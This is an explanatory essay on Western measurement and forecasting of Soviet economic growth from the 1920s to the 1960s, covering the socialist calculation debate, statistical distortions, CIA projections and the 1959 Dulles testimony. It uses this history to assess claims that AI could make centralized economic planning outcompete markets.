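# What mistaken forecasts of Soviet economic growth teach about predicting AI centralization

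## Central planning, growth rates and the claim about AI

In a command economy, a central authority sets output targets and allocates inputs, and market prices play little part. The Soviet Union had one from its first five-year plan in 1928 until shortly before the country broke up in 1991. From the 1950s to the 1980s, Western economists, textbook authors and the CIA forecast how fast the Soviet economy would grow. Some expected it to become larger than the American economy, and Paul Samuelson included a chart showing this in his best-selling economics textbook. Since about 2016, some people have made a related forecast that economies centralized with the help of artificial intelligence will outcompete decentralized ones. The Soviet forecasts are useful for judging this claim because they included dates and numbers, and the outcomes are now known.

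### How a command economy worked

The Soviet state owned most of the means of production. Gosplan, the state planning committee, turned the leadership's priorities into output targets and tried to match the planned supply of each main material to its planned use. For most of the period, industrial ministries then divided the targets among their enterprises and arranged who would deliver what to whom.

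Gur Ofer (1988), in *Soviet Economic Growth*, a survey of the Western research, describes how central planning worked from day to day. The five-year plan set the direction, and the annual plan turned it into orders. Planners made the orders "taut", asking for more than an enterprise could comfortably deliver, partly to extract effort. Managers earned rewards by hitting the annual output target. Enterprises could not all meet taut plans at once, so planners also ranked the sectors, and when steel ran short, low-priority users went without.

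Enterprises paid each other at prices that officials set and that seldom reflected scarcity, so profit meant little. A manager short of bearings could not simply bid more for them. Managers usually coped by hoarding parts, making them in a side workshop, or sending out a *tolkach*, an unofficial "expediter", to secure supplies. If an enterprise overspent, the authorities bailed it out, which the Hungarian economist János Kornai called the "soft budget constraint". A manager who stopped the line to install a better machine risked missing that year's target, which is a large part of why innovation was slow.

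Ofer thought such a system performed best just after the leadership had set a course and much worse when the course had to change. But it could move resources on a huge scale. Consumption's share of Soviet output fell from 73 percent in 1928 to 55 percent in 1980, which left far more for investment and defence.

### What GNP and a growth rate measure

Gross national product (GNP) is the value of everything a country's residents produce in a year. To combine steel, bread and haircuts into one total, statisticians need a price for each. They exclude inflation by valuing different years' output at the same prices. The growth rate is the percentage by which this total rises from one year to the next.

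Small differences in annual growth rates compound. By Ofer's figures, Soviet GNP grew 5.7 percent a year in the 1950s and 2.0 percent a year in the early 1980s. An economy doubles in twelve to thirteen years at the first rate and in thirty-five years at the second.

GNP is calculated from prices and quantities, and both are suspect in a command economy. Officials set the prices, and the quantities are reported by managers whose rewards depend on them. Mark Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, calls this a strong illustration of Goodhart's law, the rule that an indicator becomes distorted once it is used to control behaviour. GNP also leaves things out in every economy, but some omissions, such as the hours people spent standing in line, mattered more in the Soviet Union than elsewhere.

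### Mises, Lange and Hayek

Before the first five-year plan existed, economists were already arguing over whether central planning could work at all. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) date the dispute from an essay by the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises.

Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, allowed that a socialist state could have money and a sort of market in consumer goods. People would swap cigars for cigarettes, and a rate of exchange would emerge. But if the state owns all the ore, machines and factories, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no price. Mises's example is a new railway, which would make it cheaper to move some goods but would use up labour, iron, coal and machinery. To judge whether the saving justifies the expense, planners need to compare the two in money, but without prices for the inputs they have only a list of physical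 quantities with no common unit. They could still order the railway, but they could not tell, before or after, whether it was a waste. Mises made an exception for an imaginary economy in which nothing ever changes, where planners could keep repeating whatever a competitive market had last arrived at.

Soviet planners had prices. Yuri Maltsev, a former economist at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, put the number at 22 million in a foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay. By Mises's argument, these were the wrong kind of prices because they didn't come from bids by owners who had something to lose.

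The Polish economist Oskar Lange agreed with Mises that planners need prices, but argued that they could get them without private owners. In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, Lange (1936) proposed a Central Planning Board that sets a price for every input, starting from arbitrary figures. Managers must take those prices as given, choose the cheapest method of production, and produce up to the point where one more unit costs as much as it sells for. The board raises the price of anything in shortage and lowers the price of anything in surplus. Suppose it prices steel at 100 roubles a tonne, and factories ask for 12 million tonnes while the mills offer 10 million. The board raises the price, some factories switch to other materials, the mills produce more, and the gap narrows. Lange claimed that this system would distribute income more equally than a real market and keep long-term investment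 steadier.

The procedure works only if the price corrections eventually converge. Lange had assumed they would, as he acknowledged in a 1967 essay that proposed using computers for the task instead. The Soviet Union never tried the procedure. Its planners allocated inputs mainly by quantity and left many prices unchanged for years, so Soviet experience tests Lange's proposal only indirectly.

Friedrich Hayek argued that writing the planning problem as a set of equations assumes away the hard part, because nobody has the data the equations need. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, separated scientific knowledge, which a panel of experts might well have, from "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty. Someone else knows of an idle machine, or of surplus stock that could cover an interruption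 in supplies. Such knowledge goes out of date quickly, and it is lost when statisticians compile totals for a central office, because the totals combine items that differ in place and quality. Hayek concluded that decisions have to be left to the "man on the spot".

That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argued that prices provide this information. If a source of tin fails, or someone finds a new use for tin, its price rises. Users across the world then economize on tin and switch to substitutes, whose prices also rise. Hardly any of these users need to know why the price of tin rose.

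Later writers added the word "tacit", which does not appear in Hayek's essay, for knowledge that people use but cannot readily write down or send to someone else. Dispersed knowledge is not always tacit. A clerk could report by telephone that a provincial warehouse holds unused roof tiles, but a furnace operator may be unable to explain at all how they can feel when the melt is ready. Better communications therefore help much more with the first kind of knowledge than with the second.

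Hayek also raised an objection about motives, which would hold even if the planning board knew a great deal. As the economist Jacek Kochanowicz recounts in an introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises, Hayek asked in 1940 what would make Lange's managers follow the rules and how many inspectors the board would need to check their calculations.

The knowledge argument does not prove that free markets are best in general. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) cites Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi, who read Hayek's market as an algorithm whose performance depends on institutions, competition and the type of knowledge it has to process. The argument also does not imply a particular growth rate, because an economy can waste a great deal and still grow fast if it invests enough. In 1988, Ofer judged that history had so far refuted both the early boast that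 Soviet planning was the wave of the future and the early prediction that it was bound to fail.

### The claim that AI changes the argument

Some writers now claim that AI removes the obstacle Hayek described. The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a popular version of the argument in *The Atlantic* in 2018, excerpted by Democracy Digest as *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*. He wrote that machine learning works better with more data to analyse, so AI "might make centralized systems far more efficient than diffuse systems". *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives a formal economic version, in which AI writes down knowledge that used to be tacit and lets a central office process more of it. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* commentator Martin Sandbu went further and argued that AI makes a socialist economy possible in this century, according to INDEP's *Financial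 Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026). The blog Streetwise Professor published a scornful reply, *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, which restated Hayek's case that much of the relevant information is local and that people never articulate it.

These writers use different senses of AI centralization, which can mean a shift of economic decisions to a state planner, to a few large firms, or to headquarters within a firm. Sandbu writes about the socialist economy, which fits the first sense. The columnist Thomas Edsall, whom Hot Air's *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning* (2026) quotes at length, thinks private corporations and their chief executives are more likely than governments to do the planning. Hayek also considered this possibility, and called monopoly the "halfway house" between central planning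 and competition. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model a headquarters and its local managers, as in a chain of cafés, and then draw conclusions about industries and whole economies. The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on their chapter, says he has "quibbles" about extending that model to command economies.

The quibble is serious for anyone using Soviet evidence. A chain that takes every decision away from its café managers still buys its coffee at market prices, sells to customers who can go elsewhere, and can go bankrupt. Mises similarly observed that state-owned enterprises inside market economies could calculate because the private trade around them supplied prices. A state planner who replaces those markets loses the prices. Soviet experience therefore bears directly on AI centralization in the hands of a state planner, but it is only a loose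 analogy for centralization in the hands of large firms or of headquarters within a firm.

### Four things a forecaster can get wrong

Economists' record on the Soviet Union differs across four predictions: how fast the economy would grow, how large it was, when it would overtake the American economy, and whether the system would survive. The common verdict that "economists got the Soviet Union wrong" treats them as one.

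The growth rate caused the least trouble, at least in retrospect. Harrison compares the CIA's last estimate of average annual growth from 1950 to 1987, 3.8 percent, with that of Grigorii Khanin, a Soviet economist and one of the fiercest critics of the official statistics. Khanin's figure was also 3.8 percent, though for net material product, a narrower measure that leaves out many services. The official Soviet figure was 5.2 percent. Khanin and the CIA disagreed about timing. Khanin estimated that growth fell below 1 percent in the early 1980s, while the CIA put it somewhat under 2 percent. These are estimates of past growth, but a forecaster who extrapolates has to start from them.

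Estimates of Soviet income per head in the late 1980s ranged from 12 to 57 percent of the American figure. Harrison attributes most of the spread among non-Soviet estimates to judgments about how much to discount Soviet goods for poor quality, narrow variety and unavailability. People who disagreed this much about the level of output could still agree on its growth, because cutting the value of Soviet output by a third in every year lowers the level by a third without changing the growth rate.

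The overtaking year, the year in which a smaller and faster-growing economy is projected to match a larger one, depends on the other two numbers and inherits the errors in both. If the Soviet economy is a fraction *r* of the American one, and the two grow at constant rates *s* and *a*, the number of years until they are equal is

ln(1/*r*) ÷ ln((1 + *s*)/(1 + *a*)).

Ofer puts Soviet GNP at about 40 percent of American GNP in 1955. If Soviet GNP kept growing at its 1950s rate of 5.7 percent and American GNP grew at an assumed 3 percent, the formula has the Soviet Union catching up in 35 years, in 1990. If Soviet growth is one percentage point lower, the date moves to 2011. If growth is unchanged but Soviet GNP starts at 30 percent of American GNP, the date moves to about 2002. At the Soviet growth rate of the early 1980s, 2 percent, the Soviet Union never catches up. The Soviet Union did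 not overtake the United States, but the premise behind the forecasts was not foolish when people made them. Harrison finds that from 1928 to 1973 the Soviet economy was on a path to catch up with the United States eventually, and that the catching up then stopped abruptly.

Whether a state survives is a separate question from how fast its economy grows, because slow and wasteful economies can last for decades. Harrison judged that the economy Leonid Brezhnev left behind in 1982 had serious problems but "was not yet a hopeless case". Ofer, writing in the 1980s, still treated it as an open question whether Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms could restore growth. Even an exact forecast of the slowdown would not, by itself, have been a reason to expect the Soviet state to dissolve in December 1991.

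## How Soviet output was measured, 1928 to 1962

Forecasters had to choose among very different estimates of past Soviet growth. By the government's figures, national income in 1950 was more than eight times its 1928 level, and industrial production was more than eleven times. Harrison (2000), in *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955*, compares these with the main Western estimates, which range from two to three times for national income and three to seven times for industrial production. Western economists worked largely from published Soviet data, so much of the gap comes from how each side added it up.

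### Problems with the official totals

Most specialists came to doubt that Moscow invented its output figures. During the Second World War the Germans captured a Soviet plan for 1941 marked "not for publication", which the Americans later took from them. Its targets matched the ones Moscow had announced, as Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman (1962) report in *The Data*, a chapter of their book on Soviet industry. This is good evidence that the announced targets were genuine, but weaker evidence that the reported results were. The authorities did withhold a great deal. From 1938 to 1956 they published almost no absolute output figures for industry, and usually gave percentages of a base that outsiders did not know.

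The economist Abram Bergson, who led the main American effort to recalculate Soviet national income, argued in 1953 that the Russians did not generally practise "falsification in the sense of free invention". But he also said that nearly all the known defects in Soviet statistics made the economy look better than it was, and that the authorities were "notably tolerant" of them (quoted in Rosefielde 2003, *Tea Leaves and Productivity*).

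Some of these defects came from the choice of what to count. Official national income was net material product, which excluded services such as schooling and medicine. The official industrial total added up the gross value of goods leaving every factory, so steel counted once at the mill and again as part of a tractor. The 1928 figure also left out small workshops, so as factories took over their trade, shoes that a village cobbler would once have made counted as new output. Correcting for the workshops alone lowers the official rise in industrial production between 1928 and 1955 from about 21-fold to 17-fold.

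The prices used to value output distorted the output figures more. Planners could set targets for coal or electricity in physical units, but a factory making many kinds of machine needed a target in roubles. If planners had used current prices, managers could have met the target by charging more. So planners valued everything at 1926/27 prices, and had to invent them for goods that did not exist in that year. In the early years, a new product was usually priced at its cost when mass production began, or at its average cost over the first three months. These prices were too high, because costs are highest at the start of production and the general price level was rising fast. It rose between three and five times from 1928 to 1937, by Bergson's figures.

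Suppose a shovel has a 1926/27 price of 1 rouble, and a new electric motor enters the price list in 1935 at 400 roubles. By 1938 inflation has raised the cost of a shovel to 4 roubles, while mass production has cut the cost of a motor to 200. At 1938 costs, a motor is worth 50 shovels, but in the official total it counts as 400. A factory that makes one motor instead of 50 shovels therefore appears to have increased its output eightfold, although the value of its output at 1938 costs is the same.

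Planners knew about this and told enterprises to scale new prices back to the 1926/27 level. The enterprises made the smallest adjustment they could get away with. Planners usually found out too late, and their superiors had forbidden them to lower a result once it was public. Harrison calls the outcome "hidden inflation", meaning price increases that the statistics record as growth.

Although machinery had the most new products, they did not enter the list at inflated prices, because machinery prices were falling on average. Richard Moorsteen, an American economist, followed 191 machinery products. On a middle estimate from his data, machinery output rose about 13-fold from 1928 to 1937, more than the 10-fold rise in the corrected official figure. The overstatement arose when statisticians added machinery to other output. In 1937 heavy industry, defence and machine-building made up 50 percent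 of industrial output at plan prices but only 35 percent at the prices factories charged, so the total gave far too much weight to the fastest-growing part of industry. For 1928 to 1955, Harrison compares the official 17-fold rise with Western estimates of roughly six- to sevenfold.

Nutter and colleagues showed that an outsider could find the official index wrong with simple arithmetic. According to the index, Soviet industrial production in 1955 was 27 times that of 1913, while American production was 4.7 times its 1913 level. Russian industry produced about 14 percent as much as American industry in 1913, so if the index were right, it would have produced about 80 percent as much by 1955. Soviet officials were claiming only 36 percent.

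### Managers, inspectors and the "family relationship"

All these calculations started from factory reports. Joseph Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), which drew on émigrés' accounts, mostly of the 1930s, explained why those reports tended to overstate output. Managers were rewarded for output, and the chief accountant, the Communist Party secretary and other control officials were supposed to stop them from inflating it. But these officials shared in the bonuses and prestige when the plant met its plan, and could expect trouble when it did not. Berliner described a "family relationship" in which they overlooked a successful director's tricks or helped with them.

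Levy and Peart (2006), in *The fragility of a discipline when a model has monopoly status*, use this passage to argue that an accountant who sympathises with the manager will distort figures in the manager's favour without being ordered or bribed to.

The rest of the system did little to prevent overcounting. Workers on piece rates, who made up more than three-quarters of the industrial workforce in 1955, also gained when output was overcounted. Nutter and colleagues mention a clerk who weighed coal and was paid by the amount recorded. Customers seldom complained about short deliveries because they were often glad to get anything. Statistical offices could check a ministry's sums in several ways, but they could not directly check the figures that factories reported. As late as 1953, only 3 or 4 percent of their staff had electrical adding machines.

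Managers could also meet a target honestly and still produce the wrong things. The economist Alec Nove told a story, possibly apocryphal, about a factory that made only small nails when its plan specified a number and only large ones when it specified weight. If officials changed the unit of measurement, the factory could report an increase by changing its product mix, without any extra effort.

Padding output by a constant percentage would not have changed the measured growth rate. Nutter and colleagues thought that padding probably inflated growth measured from 1913 or 1928, because those years came before the pressure of the plans, but they saw no reason to think it kept getting worse afterwards. They could not quantify it, but expected the least padding in defence plants, where customers checked carefully, and the most in consumer goods.

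### The index-number effect

Even perfect data would have left a wide range of possible growth rates. Suppose an economy makes 10 machines and 100 loaves of bread in the first year, and 50 machines and 120 loaves some years later. The price of a machine falls from 10 roubles to 2 over that time because the country has learned to make machines cheaply, while a loaf costs 1 rouble in both years.

At the early prices, output rises from 200 roubles (10 × 10 + 100 × 1) to 620 (50 × 10 + 120 × 1), a factor of 3.1. At the late prices, the same quantities give a rise from 120 roubles to 220, a factor of 1.83. This difference is the index-number effect, and it appears whenever output grows fastest for the goods whose relative prices fall most.

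Both answers are valid. The first is calculated using the value machines have in a country with few of them, and the second using their value in a country with many.

Economists often call this the Gerschenkron effect, after Alexander Gerschenkron, who studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1951. Dikhanov (1999), in *A Critique of CIA Estimates of Soviet Performance from the Gerschenkron Perspective*, gives an American example. Between 1899 and 1939, American machinery output grew more than 15-fold at 1899 prices but did not quite double at 1939 prices. Gerschenkron valued Soviet machinery in 1939 dollars, which avoided Soviet prices, and found that output in 1937 was a little over five times the 1928 level, compared with eleven times in the official figures. Gerschenkron and Nimitz (1952), in *A dollar index of Soviet petroleum output, 1927-28 to 1937*, applied the same dollar valuation to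 oil products.

Estimates of growth in the whole Soviet economy from 1928 to 1937 varied almost as widely as in the example with the loaves. Bergson calculated that GNP rose 2.75 times when valued at 1928 costs, or 11.9 percent a year, and 1.62 times when valued at 1937 costs, or 5.5 percent a year. Moorsteen found that machinery output rose 18-fold at 1928 prices, 9-fold at 1937 prices and 5.5-fold at 1955 prices. Much of the spread in the machinery figures comes from tractors and motor vehicles, whose prices fell by more than half between 1928 and 1937 while their share of machinery output rose from 1 percent to 37 percent.

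Several disputes about Soviet growth in the 1930s were disputes about which year's prices to use. With price weights from 1937 or close to it, the independent estimates of national income that Harrison collects range only from 1.6 to 1.7 times the 1928 level. The choice of prices made less difference for later years. From 1937 to 1955, Bergson's GNP rises 2.16 times at 1937 costs and 2.09 times at 1950 costs. The choice therefore matters a great deal for judging Stalin's first two five-year plans, but much less for projecting growth from the 1950s.

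### Bergson's adjusted factor cost

Bergson set out to measure all of Soviet GNP. He started with how the country used its output, valuing household consumption, public services, defence and investment in the roubles actually paid for them.

These roubles were a poor guide to cost because a heavy sales tax, the turnover tax, fell mainly on consumer goods, while subsidies held down the prices of some other products. Suppose a coat and a drill both sell for 100 roubles, but 60 roubles of the coat's price is tax. The drill took two and a half times as much labour and capital to make, yet the two count the same in market roubles. Bergson subtracted the turnover tax and added back the subsidies. Official profits were also arbitrary, so he replaced them with a standard charge for the use of capital. The result, "adjusted factor cost", estimates the cost of the labour and capital used to produce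 each part of GNP. Finally, he removed inflation by revaluing each year's output at the costs of a single year, then repeated this with a different year's costs to show the index-number effect.

By this method GNP grew about 4.7 percent a year from 1928 to 1955 at 1937 costs, despite the war, and 7.6 percent from 1950 to 1955. Even at 1928 costs, which yield higher growth rates, Bergson's annual rate for 1928 to 1937 is more than four percentage points below the official one. Bergson attributed this gap mainly to the pricing of new goods. Rosefielde cites a recalculation by Stanley Cohn that pointed to other causes as well.

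Rosefielde also questions the central step, arguing that removing sales tax is ordinary practice in national accounts everywhere, and that adding a capital charge to a price an official made up does not reveal what the economy gave up to make the product. This seems right, although adjusted factor cost does remove some known distortions from Soviet prices. It cannot recover the prices that Mises said a socialist economy would lack.

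### The CIA's sums by sector

The CIA began its own estimates in the 1950s and first tried something close to Bergson's approach, deflating each use of GNP by a price index. Noren writes in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy* that the attempt mostly failed. The agency's analysts then switched to estimating real growth separately for industry, agriculture, transport and the other producing sectors, using figures from statistical handbooks, journals and newspapers. They combined the sectors according to their weights in GNP, taken from national accounts they had built themselves and adjusted towards factor cost.

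Suppose industry is 30 percent of GNP and grows 9 percent in a year, agriculture is another 30 percent and grows 4 percent, and everything else grows 5 percent. GNP then grows 2.7 + 1.2 + 2.0 = 5.9 percent. If the analysts have the weights wrong, and industry is actually 40 percent of GNP and agriculture 20 percent, the correct growth rate is 6.4 percent. The hard part was measuring agriculture, where the CIA distrusted the official harvest figures enough to compile its own output index.

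The CIA found that Soviet industrial output grew 8.6 percent a year from 1956 to 1959 and 6.7 percent a year from 1960 to 1963. Official Soviet claims were about two percentage points higher. A 1982 CIA report put average GNP growth from 1953 to 1975 at 5.1 percent a year.

### Nutter's index of industrial output

G. Warren Nutter worked on the Soviet economy at the CIA before directing a study of it for the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private American institute. Kuehn's *Before NBER* says that in 1951 and 1952 he was acting chief of the CIA branch that assessed economic capabilities. His later study covered only industry, which by the Soviet definition includes mining, logging, fishing and electricity.

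Nutter built his index from physical quantities, such as tonnes of steel, metres of cloth and numbers of locomotives, instead of the official rouble totals. He weighted each series by prices or costs, using 1928 weights up to 1937 and 1955 weights from 1940, with an average of the two in between. Harrison points out that changing the weights does little to reduce the index-number effect, because nearly all of it arises before 1937, when the index still uses 1928 weights. With fixed weights, civilian industrial output in 1955 is 6.8 times its 1928 level at 1928 prices and 4.6 times at 1955 prices.

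Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman (1962) estimate in *Summary* that all Soviet industry grew 6.9 percent a year from 1928 to 1955, or 6.5 percent excluding territory gained around the Second World War. Machinery and equipment, including weapons, grew 14.7 percent a year and consumer goods 4.2 percent. From 1913 to 1955, industry grew more slowly than it had under the last tsars, though the tsarist data are sparse.

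The table gives average annual growth in percent, calculated from the index numbers that Harrison collects.

| Estimate | Valued at | 1928–37 | 1950–55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official national income | 1926/27 prices, later 1952 prices | 16.2 | 10.9 |
| Bergson, GNP | 1928 factor cost | 11.9 | no estimate |
| Bergson, GNP | 1937 factor cost | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| Official industrial production | 1926/27 prices, later 1952 prices | 18.1 | 13.0 |
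| Nutter and colleagues, industrial output | moving weights | 12.1 | 9.6 |

The lowest estimate of growth can be too low, even when all the estimates were meant to correct for exaggeration. Harrison explains how this can happen with machinery. Nutter's machinery figures rest on a fairly small number of broad products. If a factory switches from making small tractors to making the same number of large ones, a simple count of tractors shows no growth. When the International tractor replaced the Fordson, which was half as heavy and half as powerful, Moorsteen counted each new tractor as two old ones. Moorsteen's higher estimate for machinery is probably closer to the truth.

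### Comparing the two economies in roubles and dollars

An economist comparing the size of the Soviet and American economies has to value both at the same prices, so the index-number effect applies again. Each country makes relatively more of what is cheap at home, so each looks bigger at the other's prices. Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman estimate in *Industrial Growth* (1962) that Soviet industrial output in 1955 was 23 percent of American output in dollars and 20 percent in roubles. These figures cover only industry, while Ofer's estimate of about 40 percent for 1955 covers all of GNP.

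The usual compromise is the Fisher index, which is the square root of the product of the two ratios. Here it comes to about 21 percent. In the example with the loaves, it combines growth of 3.1 times and 1.83 times into 2.38 times. Gerschenkron thought there was "nothing meaningful" in averaging two results as far apart as the American machinery figures. The index treats both countries alike, but it doesn't value output at the prices of either country.

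Readers had to know whether a comparison was averaged or made in dollars alone. For 1960 the CIA put Soviet GNP at 48 percent of American GNP on an averaged basis, while the Soviet statistical office put net material product at 58 percent of the American level in dollars alone. Using a later comparison of the Soviet Union with Austria, Dikhanov estimates that averaging lowers a dollar-only ratio by about a fifth, which would turn 58 percent into about 46.

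Many Westerners put Soviet industrial output in 1955 at 33 percent of American output. That figure apparently came from a different shortcut, comparing output product by product, and it was too high because American industry made many things that Soviet industry did not make at all. The error affects forecasts of when Soviet industry would catch up. If both had kept growing at their 1950 to 1955 rates, 9.6 percent for Soviet industry and 5.3 percent for American, catching up would have taken about 28 years from a starting ratio of 33 percent, and more than ten years longer from 21 percent.

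### Quality, shortages and waste

None of these methods adjusted much for quality. Economists who valued a Soviet shoe and an American shoe at the same price were treating them as equally good. In *The Product Mix*, Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman (1962) collect complaints from the Soviet press that show how generous this assumption was to Soviet goods. In the late 1920s, a Soviet commission found that galoshes lasted half as long as in 1913. In the 1930s, a bolt of cotton cloth about forty metres long did not count as defective until it had more than eight holes and seventeen stains. A shoemaker wrote to *Pravda* in 1957 that new shoes often needed repair within two or three weeks.

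Nove warned against making too much of such stories. The Soviet press published complaints when the authorities wanted a campaign, and faulty door handles in hotels did not prove that locomotives were bad. Weapons and some heavy machinery were as good as Western products or better. Poor quality certainly made the Soviet economy look larger than it was. Its effect on measured growth is less clear, because growth is overstated only while quality is getting worse. Quality seems to have declined in the 1920s and during the first five-year plan, but it improved in much of industry during the second. Statisticians missed some improvements, such as better machine tools, and this lowered measured growth.

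Shortages were just as hard to record, because an index built on total tonnage can show success even when particular products are in short supply. In 1954 the iron and steel ministry beat its target for rolled metal by 173,000 tonnes but fell 155,000 tonnes short on special steel sections that its customers badly needed.

Waste could even add to measured output. In 1956 a group of machine builders told *Pravda* that they had spent 1,089 hours machining one part of a grinder and then melted it down because the casting, which came from another plant, had blisters. If the foundry had reported that casting as finished output, it stayed in the foundry's total.

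By the 1960s Bergson was also worried about whether the growth served consumers. A state that holds down consumption to build steel mills will show fast growth at factor cost, whether or not its citizens would have chosen to save that much. Bergson wrote that some of the rapid growth was a form of waste when judged by what consumers wanted.

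## Forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake the American, 1954 to 1964

Western economists in the 1950s disagreed about how far to trust Soviet statistics, but nearly all of them thought the Soviet economy was growing faster than the American one. If that continued, the Soviet economy would eventually overtake, and for growth rates of a few percent a year the formula for the date shortens to:

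years to overtake = ln(size ratio) ÷ (difference in growth rates).

The size ratio is American GNP divided by Soviet GNP. If American GNP is twice as large, the ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm is 0.693. If Soviet GNP then grows 3 percentage points a year faster than American GNP, it catches up in 0.693 ÷ 0.03, or about 23 years.

| Soviet growth exceeds American growth by | Years to overtake from 50 percent of American GNP | Years to overtake from 40 percent |
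|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 23 | 31 |
| 2 points | 35 | 46 |
| 1 point | 69 | 92 |

A mistake about an economy's growth rate usually throws off a forecast more than a mistake about its size, because the difference between two growth rates is much smaller than either rate. Suppose a forecaster expects 6 percent growth in the Soviet Union and 4 percent in the United States, and the rates turn out to be 5.5 and 4.5. Each forecast is off by only half a percentage point, but the difference between the rates halves, so the time the Soviet economy needs to catch up doubles from 35 years to 69.

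### The CIA's projection of 1954

In December 1954, CIA economists completed *Long-Run Soviet Economic Growth*, a projection to 1975. The Soviet economy was booming, growing 7.6 percent a year between 1950 and 1955 by Bergson's later estimate. For everything outside farming, the economists calculated output from projections of the number and skill of workers, the stock of capital, and the combined effect of technology, management and other factors, rather than simply extending the boom. For farming, they assumed a level of output and estimated the labour and capital it would need.

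This was an early use of a production function, a formula that calculates output from capital, labour and how efficiently they are used. Noren writes that such analysis was then at an early stage in the West, and credits the economists with considering that each addition of capital might raise output by less than the last.

The economists expected Soviet GNP to rise from $103 billion in 1953 to between $250 billion and $290 billion in 1975, according to the conclusions Noren reprints in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance*. That is 4.2 to 4.8 percent a year, and they thought 5 percent or more unlikely. They reached the higher figure by assuming that the leadership would hold down consumption to invest more. In both cases they assumed that the cold war would continue, foreign trade would grow little and the political system would not fundamentally change. They expected farming to hold back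 growth the most, with farm output rising by only 60 to 80 percent by 1975 while the rest of the economy grew by 170 to 260 percent.

They put American growth at 3.4 percent a year, which would raise GNP from $350 billion to $735 billion. On these figures Soviet GNP would rise from 29 percent of American GNP to between 34 and 39 percent, while the gap in dollars kept widening. The conclusions give no year in which the Soviet economy would overtake the American. Even with the faster Soviet growth rate, the formula puts that year in the 2040s.

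The forecast was close to the CIA's 1982 estimate of 5.1 percent annual growth for the same period. Noren's history of the agency's work gives the 1954 projection as 4.2 or 5.2 percent, which would make the upper figure almost exact. But the conclusions themselves give 4.8 percent rather than 5.2, and the dollar amounts agree with them, so the CIA's economists probably erred slightly on the low side. If they had extended Bergson's 7.6 percent instead, they would have projected a GNP five times as large by 1975. They projected one 2.4 to 2.8 times as large, and growth of 5.1 percent a year would make it 3.0 times as large.

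### The CIA's projection of 1956

Projecting from inputs did not guarantee a cautious answer. Less than two years later, in a paper for a NATO study, the agency projected growth of 7 percent a year from 1960 to 1975. The CIA's *Soviet Gross National Product, 1960-1975* (1956) sets out the formula for industry, which here includes construction and transport:

P = L^0.6 × K^0.4 × E

P is industrial output, L is labour adjusted for education, K is the capital stock and E is efficiency, each measured as a multiple of its 1960 level. The exponents mean that a 1 percent increase in labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, and a 1 percent increase in capital raises it by about 0.4 percent. The analysts took the exponents partly from studies of the United States and other countries, and partly from a statistical fit to data on Soviet industry from 1928 to 1955.

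The forecasters expected that by 1975 there would be 1.68 times as many industrial workers as in 1960, each 1.26 times as productive because of better schooling. They expected capital to grow to 4.82 times its 1960 level and efficiency to 1.15 times. On these assumptions, labour multiplies output by (1.68 × 1.26)^0.6, or 1.57, and capital multiplies it by 4.82^0.4, or 1.88. With the gain in efficiency, industrial output reaches about 3.4 times its 1960 level.

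The forecast depended heavily on that nearly fivefold increase in capital, which required investment to rise from 30 to 44 percent of GNP while consumption fell from 57 to 46 percent. The analysts set the growth of consumption and defence roughly in line with the early 1950s and the Sixth Five-Year Plan, and gave investment whatever was left. Their inputs therefore still relied on recent trends, and they had not really predicted that Soviet leaders would choose this shift from consumption to investment.

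Soviet leaders soon abandoned the Sixth Plan as too ambitious. Consumption never fell that far either. Ofer puts it at 55 percent of output in 1980. Growth averaged 5.1 percent over 1953 to 1975 and was slower after 1960, so the 1956 projection was about two points too high, and possibly more.

### Dulles and the hearings of 1959

The public heard much more about the forecasts of fast Soviet growth than about the one from 1954. In April 1958 the director of the CIA, Allen Dulles, spoke to 700 delegates of the US Chamber of Commerce during a recession, which he called "an expensive luxury", according to *Time*. He warned that Soviet growth was part of the most serious challenge the United States had ever faced in peacetime (Trachtenberg 2018, *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*).

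Dulles gave much more detail in November 1959, in testimony to a subcommittee of Congress's Joint Economic Committee that was comparing the two economies. *Statement by Allen W. Dulles* (1959) put Soviet GNP at about 45 percent of American GNP and estimated that it had grown about 7 percent a year from 1950 to 1958, twice the American rate. If Soviet industry kept growing at 8 or 9 percent, he said, the gap would be "dangerously narrowed" by 1970 unless American industry grew faster.

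Dulles warned that the gap would narrow but gave no date for the Soviet economy to overtake the American. His figures imply about 1982, because the formula gives 23 years if Soviet output starts at 45 percent of American output and the two economies grow at 7 and 3.5 percent a year. The Soviet growth rate was uncertain. Dulles told the subcommittee that other estimates for similar periods ran from 6 to 9 percent, a range almost as wide as the difference between the two countries' growth rates. Ofer later put Soviet growth in the 1950s at 5.7 percent. Changing only that number moves the date from 1982 to about 1995.

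The subcommittee also had a more sceptical study, from the National Bureau of Economic Research project that Nutter directed. It estimated that Soviet industry grew 3.9 percent a year from 1913 to 1955. According to figures in Nutter's later book, American industry grew about 3.8 percent a year over the same period. A forecaster who projected from that period would hardly have expected the Soviet Union to catch up.

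Dulles thought the years from 1913 to 1928 were no help in forecasting because they were years of war, revolution and chaos. Russia made a little over four million tons of steel in both 1913 and 1928. Some people pointed out that American industry had once grown as fast as Soviet industry. Dulles replied that it had done so before the First World War, with mass immigration, foreign capital and low defence spending, none of which the Soviet Union had enjoyed for long.

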